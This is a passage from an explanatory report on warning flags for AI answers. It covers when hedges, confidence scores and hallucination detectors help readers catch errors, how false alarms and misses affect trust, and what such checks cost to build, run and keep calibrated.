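ChatGPT produced these contradictions on its own, in its explanations for three of the 12 wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed in other ways that made the errors easier to notice, so this comparison is weaker than the one for links. Seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer even though the evidence against it was on the same screen.

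Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. This flag would be unusually helpful because it could show the reader two statements that cannot both be true. The researchers did not test it, and contradictions in a long or technical answer could be much harder to judge than those about Brazil.

### Do flags help by making checking cheaper?

One explanation for these results is that a flag helps when it makes an answer easier to check, and does little when it only adds a score. This explanation draws on a cost-benefit theory from research on AI explanations. Bo and colleagues cite that theory to explain why people ignored advice that took too much effort to use. The explanation fits several of the results but is incomplete.

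A simple calculation shows the idea. Checking is worth the effort if

*p* × *d* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, as the reader sees it, *d* is the chance that a check would lead to the right answer, *v* is the value of getting it right, and *c* is the cost of checking. A score mainly changes *p*. A good link can lower *c* and raise *d*.

Experiments often give people little reason to check an AI's answers. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of up to 26 cents for eight answers, or about 3 cents each if the bonuses were equal. If someone thought the AI's advice had a 50% chance of being wrong, and that more thought would correct a mistake half the time, they could expect to gain about 0.8 cents from it. Participants' base pay was about 13 cents a minute, so that gain would justify roughly four seconds of extra thought. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine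 has far more to gain from checking, and might respond more strongly to the same flag.

The explanation fits the experiment on scores well, because none of Villavicencio and colleagues' displays made it easier to check whether a medical claim was true, and none improved accuracy. It also fits the contradictions about Brazil, where a reader could find the error with one division, without leaving the page. The implicit answer instead meant that the advice took more effort to use, and people used less of it whether it was helpful or not.

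The links provide a more direct test because the researchers recorded who opened them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none and 20% when there were no links. Opening a link took effort, though, and people did so in only about a quarter of cases. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one.

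Links raised accuracy on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points overall. By a rough estimate from these figures, a little over half of that gain came from cases where someone opened a link, assuming the people who did so would otherwise have done no better than anyone else. The rest came from cases where nobody opened a link. Some people may have learned something from the web addresses alone, or become more careful when they saw that they could check. If the people who open links are more careful anyway, reading the sources accounts for less of the gain than this estimate suggests.

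Hedges are the clearest exception to the explanation. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" improved accuracy even though they made no answer easier to check. In the formula, they raised *p* for people who already had links and a search engine available. A warning that only adds doubt can therefore be enough if checking is already fairly easy and the person would not otherwise have checked.

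Like a note on a known weakness, a low score can also help users who don't check the AI's answer, if they have a better one of their own. This may be why Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that showing an AI's numerical confidence made people better at judging the sentiment of text and answering questions. Most people had no better answer of their own to the medical questions in the later experiments, so when they saw a low score, they had to check or guess.

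The effort of checking therefore seems to matter most when people can't judge an answer from their own knowledge, which is when they are most likely to ask a chatbot. But none of these experiments varied only that effort. A better test would show everyone the same answers with the same scores, but give one group a link to the source and show another group the relevant sentence from the source beside each claim. If the explanation is right, the second group should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

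## What happens when the flag itself is wrong?

False alarms, or flags on correct answers, can make people slower to act on later warnings. In some experiments, they also made people less willing to relax when there was no warning. Misses, or wrong answers left unflagged, do the most harm when people assume that unflagged answers have passed a check. Most of the evidence comes from alarms, prescribing software and news headlines, so it may not fully apply to AI answers.

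### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

An alarm informs people both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Meyer, in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), suggested that people respond to the sound and the silence separately. Students in his experiment used a warning light to help with a visual detection task modelled on controlling a production process. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

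Alarm researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and relaxing when it is silent "reliance". Since reliance on an AI usually means following its answers, "trust in silence" is a clearer name for the second response. Someone who checks a flagged date is complying, and someone who leaves an unflagged date unchecked is trusting the silence.

Ideally, readers' willingness to act on flags would depend only on precision, the share of flags that are right, and their trust in unflagged statements would depend only on the share of those statements that are correct. In the earlier example, where a detector checked an AI that gets 5% of its statements wrong, only 27% of the flags were right, but 98% of the unflagged statements were correct. A reader who got tired of the false alarms and started to doubt the unflagged statements too would be wasting effort.

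### An experiment with two faulty alarms

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people keep the two responses separate. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. This "failure" happened in half of the 80 test trials.

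One group had no help with the gauge and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials:

- The false-alarm version caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one.
- The miss version never sounded falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

The researchers told students which kind of error to expect. Students with the false-alarm version could therefore ignore the gauge until the alarm sounded, and those with the miss version could act on every alarm immediately.

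| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick error (lower is better) | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

(The report's text gives the first two joystick figures the other way round, but it also describes the perfect alarm as the better condition, so they are probably swapped.)

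Misses did not reduce compliance. When an alarm that missed some failures did sound, students reacted as fast as those with a perfect alarm. False alarms affected how students responded both when the alarm sounded and when it stayed silent. Students took about four times as long to report a real failure, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. In trials where the alarm never sounded, their joystick control was worse than with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge unnecessarily. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm.

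Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their results on the gauge task clearly support this, but joystick error did not differ significantly between the two faulty alarms. Each group had only about eight students. The false-alarm version also sounded 72 times, compared with 8 for the miss version, so some of the harm may have come from the interruptions themselves.

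### Do false alarms always do more harm?

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same asymmetry in a larger experiment with alarms that made both kinds of error. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. Students put some trust in the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but gave them no weight when red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though the green cues were still right 90% of the time. Making the green cues less accurate had no significant effect on how students responded to red.

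The asymmetry in this experiment does not arise simply because people notice false alarms more easily than misses, since every image had a visible cue and the students learned after each one whether they had been right. A later article, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports the same pattern in response times but no significant effect on people's subjective estimates.

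Other studies have found different results. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tried to reproduce the asymmetry in a simulated baggage-screening task. People reported targets faster with an aid that tended to miss them than with one that raised false alarms, but the researchers found no general difference in speed or accuracy between the two kinds of error. McCarley had also worked on the original experiment.

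Schuler's doctoral thesis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For every 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were correct, people followed alarms without checking about 7 points more often. For every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, they trusted silence about 9 points more often. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. The comparison covers only how strongly each response depends on its own kind of error, so it does not rule out the spillover from false alarms that Dixon and colleagues found.

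Two of the studies that Schuler reviews suggest that misses can be worse than false alarms. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, the precision of alarms had to fall from 90% to 70% to reduce unchecked compliance by about a quarter. Trust in the alarm's silence fell by a similar amount when the accuracy of that silence dropped only from 98% to 93%. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did better with an alarm that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each.

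How people respond to unreliable flags seems to depend largely on whether they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. According to Schuler, people who couldn't check the alarms often ignored those with low precision. People who could check ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort, but they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

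Air traffic controllers can check the radar themselves, and false alarms did not seem to make them disregard true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 warnings that aircraft might get too close, of which 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the warning appeared.

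These results are mildly encouraging for AI flags, which usually prompt a reader to check something. In Schuler's data, people checked alarms more often as precision fell, and at a precision of about 70% they were about as likely to check an alarm as to follow it without checking. But the checking figures come from only three studies, and a reader with a long AI report and a deadline may behave more like the busy operators in the chemical plant.

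### Ignored warnings in prescribing software

Doctors see rule-based warnings every day in prescribing software. A typical one appears when a new drug is on a list of drugs known to interact with something the patient already takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

Doctors often override most drug interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts on 92,272 orders in one hospital, and doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. The paper lists override rates of 58%, 88% and 95% from earlier studies and 91%, 94% and 96% from more recent ones, so the rates do not seem to have fallen over two decades of use.

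High override rates are not inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023), a study from Saudi Arabia, reports that in a sample of 46,212 medication alerts, doctors overrode 22% in emergency care, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients. Many of these alerts were about maximum doses, which may be easier to act on than alerts about possible drug interactions.

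*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that doctors who see many false alerts may start dismissing alerts automatically and miss one that could have prevented harm.

An override rate alone does not show that doctors are ignoring valid alerts. If 8 of every 100 alerts call for a change and doctors act on those 8, the override rate is 92% and every decision is right. The rate is also 92% if 50 alerts call for a change and doctors act on only 8 of them, but then they have made 42 mistakes. Someone has to review individual cases to tell which has happened.

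*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) shows how an override can be reasonable. The alerts warned that a patient's genes might slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, and prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361. They overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and the published counts imply a rate of about 4% when the patient had not. Many prescribers may have judged that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. The difference shows that they were not dismissing alerts at random, though it does not prove that each override was safe.

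Clinicians are right to ignore some alerts because the rule behind them doesn't fit the work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to verify the medicines a patient takes at home. It appears if a doctor opens the record before the pharmacist has finished part of that check, so the doctor can do nothing useful about it. The paper also describes a suicide-risk alert that responds to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. Both rules run as written, so testing the software alone would not reveal the fault. High override rates can help a hospital find such alerts.

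### What an unmarked answer implies

A warning on some items can make the rest look safer than they are. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand named this the implied truth effect in a 2020 paper on false news headlines. In their first experiment, with more than 5,000 people, warnings made false headlines slightly less believable (*d* of about 0.2). But people rated unmarked false headlines as slightly more accurate than a control group did, presumably because some assumed that fact-checkers had approved them.

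The second experiment asked people which headlines they would consider sharing. With no warnings, they would have shared about 30% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people would have shared 16% of those and 36% of the rest. At these rates, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they cover at least about a third of them. If readers of AI answers reacted the same way, a detector with lower recall than that could do more harm than good.

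Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect. People would then have shared about 27% of the unmarked false headlines, slightly fewer than with no marks, because an unmarked headline now looked unchecked. An AI product could similarly show "case found in database" beside citations that pass a lookup, so that an unmarked citation would not seem to have passed.

The experiments on AI give only indirect evidence of whether the effect applies to AI answers, so this remains unclear. The red shading on doubtful words and the notes on the AI's weak spots in hotel reviews may both have made unmarked content look safe. First-person hedges seem to have had the opposite effect, since people who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge. A hedge in the AI's own voice may make people doubt its other answers too, whereas a mark that looks like the result of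 a check may make them trust whatever is unmarked.

### When is a flag worth showing?

A designer can weigh false alarms against misses by asking whether checking a flagged statement is worth the reader's time. Suppose the reader checks flagged statements and accepts the rest. Let *p* be the chance that a statement is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the effort of checking.

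Without a flag, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the reader pays *c*, and an error still gets through if the check fails, so the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The flag is worth showing if the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

This is the earlier test of whether checking is worth a reader's effort, applied to the designer's decision. For example, if a check takes 2 minutes, finds half of all errors, and an uncaught error costs 60 minutes to repair, the threshold is

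*p* > 2 / (0.5 × 60) = 6.7%

The designer should flag statements with at least about a 7% chance of being wrong. The threshold is low because a missed error wastes 30 times as much time as a check takes. It would fall to about 1% if a link to the right passage cut the check to 30 seconds and raised *d* to 0.8. If a missed error wasted only 5 minutes, the threshold would be 80%, and few flags would be worth showing.

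The 7% test also applies to hand-written triggers. A warning on every tax answer passes if the AI gets 10% of tax questions wrong, but not if it gets 5% wrong.

The detector in the earlier example raised 130 flags on 1,000 statements, 35 of them on real errors. Checking all 130 would take 260 minutes and find 17 or 18 of those errors, which would save about 1,050 minutes. The reader would be about 790 minutes better off despite the false alarms. Checking all 1,000 statements would take 2,000 minutes and save only 1,500.

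### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is that each false alarm can make the reader less likely to check later flags. It treats every flag as a separate decision and assumes that the reader always checks. If false alarms led the reader to check only one flag in four, chosen at random, the gain of 790 minutes would shrink to about 200.

A designer can include this by adding a cost *w* for each false alarm, meaning the future loss it causes by making the reader less likely to check. The rule becomes

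*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

The threshold in the example rises from about 7% to 15% if *w* is 3 minutes, and to 30% if *w* is 10 minutes. In practice, *w* is hard to measure. It probably depends on how many false alarms the reader has already seen and how busy they are, but estimates of the size of the effect vary across studies of alarms.

The formula also assumes that *p* is accurate, so a designer would usually need to recalibrate a detector's scores before applying a 7% threshold. The formula doesn't include the harm done when a flag leads readers to reject a correct answer, or when the lack of a flag makes them less careful with the rest of the text.

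A flag's usefulness also depends on the reader. A specialist may spot an error without one, and some people would have checked anyway. For them, a flag takes up attention and adds nothing, even if *p* is high.

### Showing a cue only when it would help

*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes Pred-RC, a system that uses predictions of how each user will act to decide when to show an AI's confidence score. Fukuchi and Yamada wanted to show fewer redundant scores, partly because people may stop noticing a score that is always on the screen.

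For each task, a trained model looks at the user's history with the AI and predicts the chance that the user will hand the task over, both with the score on show (*r*₁) and without it (*r*₀). Pred-RC compares these with the AI's estimated chance of success, *a*, and shows the score if

|*r*₀ − *a*| − |*r*₁ − *a*| > threshold

In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The model predicted a 66% chance that the user would hand over the task if the score appeared and a 35% chance if it did not. Showing the score would reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of handover from about 50 points to about 20, so Pred-RC showed it. The user chose the AI, which got the answer right.

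The task was to read distorted text in CAPTCHA images, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. For each of 60 images, people chose whether to read the text themselves or leave it to an AI that was right half the time overall but much more accurate on some kinds of image than others. Fukuchi and Yamada first collected choices from 151 people, who were randomly shown the confidence score on anywhere from none to all of the images. The model trained on this data predicted people's choices with up to 82% accuracy.

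The researchers then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people. In the earlier group, people chose less well between themselves and the AI when they saw fewer scores. With Pred-RC, seeing fewer scores hardly changed how well people chose, and the difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.007). However, the comparison group came from the earlier data collection, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods.

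The measure counted a choice as correct if people used the AI when it would succeed or did the task themselves when it would fail. It did not include whether they could do the task, although they were wrong on about 16% of the images they kept. People lose nothing by giving the AI an easy image if it gets the image right, but when they keep a hard image that the AI would get wrong, they may get it wrong too.

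Pred-RC also mispredicted users' choices. One user left the first three images to the AI, saw it fail each time, and did the fourth alone. On the fifth, the model still predicted a 96% chance that the user would choose the AI, whether or not the score appeared, so Pred-RC did not show it. The user did the image alone, although the AI would have got it right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which people had learned to associate with the AI's successes.

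A chatbot would need a similar record of which answers each user accepts and checks, and much of that checking happens outside the chat. Showing cues selectively also makes a missing cue harder to interpret. An ordinary detector shows no flag when the risk score is low, but Pred-RC may show no score even when the AI is likely to fail, because it predicts that the user will avoid the AI anyway. A user who took the missing score as a good sign could then give the AI a task it is likely to fail.

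## What do flags cost to build, run and keep current?

A fixed disclaimer costs almost nothing to build or run, while measuring a model's uncertainty by asking for ten more answers costs ten times as much as the original answer. Lookups, probes and small checkers are usually cheap to run, but need a database or labelled examples, and regular maintenance. The largest cost may be the time people spend checking answers that turn out to be right.

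| Design | Cost to build | Cost to run | Access it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclaimer | One sentence | None | None | Readers stop noticing it |
| Lookup rule | Code, and sometimes a data licence | One query per name or link | The answer's text and a database | New formats, missing records, blocked requests |
| Repeated sampling | A grouping step and a threshold | Several extra answers | A model that gives varied answers | Errors the model repeats, new sampling settings |
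| Probe | Thousands of labelled answers | Almost none inside the answering model | Hidden states | A new model or subject |
| Checker or critic | Training data or a prompt | At least one more model pass | The answer's text, plus a source for a grounding checker | Subtler errors, unfamiliar kinds of text |

### Building a flag

A lookup can be a very short program, like the link checker that Rao and colleagues built, but a reliable one has to handle exceptions, such as websites that block programs. Data can cost more than code. A lookup that recognises Westlaw's case numbers, for example, needs access to a commercial database.

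A language model can write some rules. *FlyCatcher* (2026) uses one to turn software tests into checks that run alongside a program. With Claude Sonnet 4, this cost about $0.60 per test at October 2025 prices, and a successful check took a median of 15 seconds to produce. Although cheap to write, the checks slowed the test runs of three programs by about 3%, 17% and 40%. These figures would be different for checks on chatbot answers.

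Most of the cost of building a probe is labelling. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 training answers, 22,000 of them long. Claude labelled the long answers, which cost about $0.70 and took 45 seconds for each one. At that price, labelling the 22,000 long answers would cost roughly $15,400, and labelling the 10,000 long answers in the main test sets would cost another $7,000. Training the adapter version for Llama 3.1 8B took less than two hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU).

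A developer may need far fewer labels. For three of their five models, Obeso and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 long answers each, which cost about $1,400 to label, and the adapter versions still had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. A probe on Mistral Small 24B also did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own. The researchers published their data, and Liang and Wang used it to train their own probes.

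Short trivia answers take less work to label than long answers because each question comes with a correct answer. But probes trained only on short answers had AUCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

### Running costs and delay

*OpenHalDet* timed detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four sets of questions, using Llama 3.2 3B. Rathmayr and colleagues timed grounding checkers on a different GPU, so the two sets of timings are only roughly comparable.

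| Method | Extra work per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | 0.045 seconds |
| SAPLMA, a probe | None | 0.046 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers, then grouping | 4.4 seconds |
| LettuceDetect | One pass through a small model | 0.05–0.08 seconds |
| Probe on a second model | One pass through that model | 0.06–0.20 seconds |

Semantic entropy took about 100 times as long as token probability but was less accurate in this benchmark, with an average AUC of 0.64 against 0.77. The probe scored 0.58. These AUCs are rough because the samples were small. The timings also depend on what the benchmark reused. Another method, SAR, needs the same five extra answers as semantic entropy but took only 0.05 seconds, presumably because the benchmark had already generated them.

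A developer can request the extra answers in parallel, which brings the delay closer to that of one answer, but the cost stays the same.

Semantic entropy did better in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), where it was the most accurate single method on two of three question sets. A probe that predicts semantic entropy from hidden states takes less computation to run, because the model has to produce extra answers only while the developer is training the probe. Neither this probe nor one that predicts correctness was as accurate as semantic entropy on those two sets.

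The probe that Obeso and colleagues built adds almost no computation when it reads the answering model's own hidden states, but some probes add more. *HalluSAE* (2026) extracts features from 13 layers before applying its probe, and estimates that processing an answer this way takes 2.3 times as much computation. On the same scale, checking consistency across ten samples takes ten times as much computation as one pass. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) warns that a small classifier doesn't guarantee a low total cost, because a developer may also have to pay for repeated answers, feature extraction and false alarms.

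For closed models, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring the entropy of a finished answer with a separate open-weight model. As with a probe on a second model, the developer pays for an extra pass but needs only the text from the provider.

A grounding checker's design affects cost most when the source is long. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a language model reads only the short answer. A checker with 435 million parameters handles the source document and needs less than 1 GB of GPU memory. A general-purpose model acting as judge would have to read the whole document. The paper does not claim that its method is cheaper than MiniCheck, which can skip the language model entirely.

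Fact-checking by web search is the most expensive method. Anthropic lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of tokens. Checking one answer can take many searches, because a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches, as Obeso and colleagues note.

### A monthly budget for one million answers

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At that price, one million 500-token answers a month, or 500 million output tokens, would cost $5,000. This excludes any hidden reasoning, which providers usually bill as output, and the questions themselves.

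The table shows how much different flags would add to costs. It assumes that a critic reads 700 tokens (the question, answer and instructions) and writes 100, and that a GPU costs $2 an hour. The cheaper critic is GPT-6 Luna, which cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens on 10 November, according to Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026).

| Flag | Extra work | Added cost per month |
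|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclaimer | None | $0 |
| Lookup | Database queries | Servers and any licence |
| LettuceDetect (large version) | 22.5 GPU hours | $45 |
| Probe on a second model | Up to 55 GPU hours | Up to $110 |
| Critic, GPT-6 Luna | 700 tokens in, 100 out | $120 |
| Critic, GPT-6.2 Sol | 700 tokens in, 100 out | $2,400 |
| Repeated sampling | Ten extra answers | $50,000 |
| Web search | Five searches per answer | $50,000 plus tokens |

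The GPU figures are based on a processor that is always busy. A service that kept one ready all month would pay about $1,460, no matter how few answers it checked.

The $50,000 for repeated sampling doesn't include grouping the answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so testing every pair in both directions would take 90 comparisons of about 1,000 tokens each. That would add $9,000 even at GPT-6 Luna's input price. A program can save most of this by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

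Discounts on stored input have a limited effect because most of the cost here is output. Repeated requests contain the same question, so they can use these discounts. Hardwareluxx gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens for stored input on GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic also discounts stored input. Anthropic's batch service halves the price of both input and output on Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin, but results can arrive too late for a live chat.

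Any such budget will soon be out of date. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% about five weeks after announcing the model. Prices can also rise. The introductory price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon doubles after 30 November, according to TecAdmin. The cost of a flag relative to the original answer is more stable than the dollar figures, since ten extra answers from the same model will still cost ten times as much as the original.

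### The cost of users' time

Suppose 5% of the million answers are wrong. A detector with the earlier example's 10% false-alarm rate would flag 95,000 correct answers. If users spent two minutes checking each one, they would lose about 3,170 hours a month. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $95,000, or 19 times the cost of the answers.

A more expensive detector could therefore be worth paying for. One that halved the false alarms without missing more errors would save users time worth about $47,500, almost enough to pay for ten extra samples. But the company would pay for the samples while users got the benefit, so a company that considers only its own costs may choose the cheaper detector.

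A fixed disclaimer is an extreme case because it flags every answer. If people obeyed it and spent two minutes checking each one, they would spend more than 31,000 hours a month on correct answers.

### When rules go out of date

A lookup can go wrong without any change to its code. New software packages appear every day, so a rule that uses a stored list will flag real packages missing from that list, as earlier versions of Churilov's study did.

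Written policies have the same problem. If a company shortened the qualifying period for parental leave from 12 months to six, a rule still using 12 months would mark as invalid the correct answer that an employee with eight months' service qualified, and accept the outdated answer that she did not.

Format changes can be harder to notice. If a citation pattern stops matching after a court changes its style, the program extracts no citations and so raises no flags. A simple precaution is to record how many items the rule checks each day and what share it fails to find. A sudden change in either number is a reason to inspect some examples by hand.

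Model upgrades can break code as well. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic tells developers to leave out the "temperature" setting with Claude Fable 5.2. Developers often use that setting to control how much repeated answers vary, so a consistency check might need new code and a new threshold after the upgrade.

### When the answering model changes

An unchanged checker can become less reliable when the answering model improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o-mini checked the answers that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes gave to school mathematics problems. It missed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The differences among the three largest models were within the margin of error. Ibrahim and colleagues had argued that human readers have the same difficulty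 with more capable systems.

Studies seem to conflict on whether trained detectors work on a new model. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes lost only a little accuracy on text from other models. But in a pilot test for *CHORD* (2026), three types of trained detector fell close to random guessing when the researchers moved them to another model.

The studies probably changed different things. Obeso and colleagues ran the new text through the same model the probe was trained on, so the form of the hidden states didn't change. *CHORD* attributes its detectors' failures to differences in how models represent text, which suggests that it applied each detector to another model's hidden states. A developer who upgrades the answering model might therefore keep the old open model and its probe to check the new model's answers. However, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that detectors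 on smaller models generally did worse on answers from stronger ones.

Other detectors lose only some of their accuracy. *HALMES* (2026) tested detectors for models that answer questions about images. On a different model, their AUCs fell from above 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.86, with false-alarm rates of about 34%. One still caught 93% of the hallucinations, so a developer who measured only recall would have missed the problem.

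Detectors that use token probabilities may be easier to move to a new model. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) trained a detector on one model's answers and applied it to another's. The detector did better than the new model's own confidence score in 17 of 18 tests, while an older detector, LOS-Net, did so in 7. When the questions changed as well as the model, the newer detector no longer reliably beat that score.

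Detectors can become less accurate when the subject changes, even if the model stays the same. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors using internal activations did substantially worse on new sets of questions, even similar ones, and that none transferred consistently. In *OpenHalDet*, the SAPLMA probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.87 on trivia but 0.61 on a programming test. A chatbot could therefore need a new detector just because its users start asking a different kind of question.

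### Re-testing a threshold

A developer should re-test the threshold on a schedule and whenever the answering model, its instructions, the source documents or the users change. A practical routine has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of recent answers, including answers without flags. A sample of flagged answers alone can't reveal misses.
2. Label the sample with evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a person's search or a known answer.
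3. Calculate the AUC, and the recall, false-alarm rate and precision at the current threshold.
4. If the AUC has held up, choose a new threshold on half of the sample and confirm it on the other half. If the AUC has fallen, retrain or replace the detector, since a new threshold can't improve its ranking.
5. Run the new version in the background for a few days, without showing its flags, to see how many it would raise.

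The sample has to be larger than many developers might expect. If 5% of answers are wrong, 500 random answers contain only about 25 errors, so a measured recall of 70% would have a margin of error of 18 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 80 errors, or 1,600 answers. Labelling them at $0.70 each would cost about $1,120. Claude's labels were inaccurate enough that a person should review at least some of them.

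Rajput and colleagues show why the labels must be independent. In one test, they repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections of the answers that its checker had rejected. Throughout the test, the error rate among answers that reached users was about 3% by the checker's judgments. Measured against the known answers, it was 14% to 32%, and the retraining had made the small model worse. They ran the training only once, so the exact figures could vary, but an error that the checker accepts can never appear in the checker's statistics.

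### Running cheap checks first

A combined system can use inexpensive checks on every answer and save the expensive ones for what remains. A developer might start with lookups and arithmetic checks, then use token probabilities or a small grounding checker, and send only doubtful answers to a critic with web search. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the expected cost of such a system. With three stages, it is

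*c*₁ + *b*₁*c*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂*c*₃

where *c* is the cost of each stage and *b* is the share of its answers that a stage passes on. The total can't exceed the cost of running all the checks on every answer. In the paper's test, a first stage using token probabilities passed on 43% of queries, and the reported total was 72% of the full cost. Those figures don't fit the paper's description of the first stage as free, because the formula would then give at most 43%.

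The detector in the budget example would flag 130,000 of the million answers. If each flagged answer then got five web searches, the searches would cost $6,500 instead of $50,000. Suppose the search stage had the accuracy that Obeso and colleagues measured for Claude's labelling, catching 81% of errors and wrongly flagging 16% of correct items, and that its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's. The combined system would compare with the detector alone as follows:

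| | Detector alone | Detector, then search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 35,000 | 28,000 |
| Correct answers flagged | 95,000 | 15,000 |
| Precision | 27% | 65% |
| Recall | 70% | 56% |

Under the earlier assumptions (two minutes per check, half of errors found, an hour lost to each error that gets through), the second stage would save users about 2,900 hours of checking but lose them about 3,400 hours to additional errors. It would be worthwhile only if each missed error wasted less time, or if fewer false alarms made people more willing to check the remaining flags.

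*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a quick score, based on a reference table of token ranks, that runs on an ordinary processor. On FRANK, a collection of machine-written summaries, the system sent 10% of cases to an expensive detector and relied on the quick score for the rest. It kept most of the detector's accuracy, but the trade-off between accuracy and expense quickly worsened when it sent more cases to the detector. The paper leaves reasoning errors to other checks.

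Rajput and colleagues tested a system in which a checker reads every answer from a small model and sends the ones it rejects to a stronger model. On hard mathematics problems, the small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, got 39% of answers wrong. As the checker, GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of those errors, so about 16% of all answers were wrong but accepted. GPT-4.1 missed only about 5% of the errors, which reduced the share of wrong but accepted answers to about 2%, but it rejected 46% of all answers.

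They conclude that a reliable checker cancels the saving that the small model was supposed to provide. Most of the cost came from using a small model on problems that were too hard for it, rather than from the checker's errors. A perfect checker would still have rejected 39% of the answers, and the published rates imply that about four in five of GPT-4.1's rejections were right. The 46% also leaves out the cost of having GPT-4.1 read every answer.
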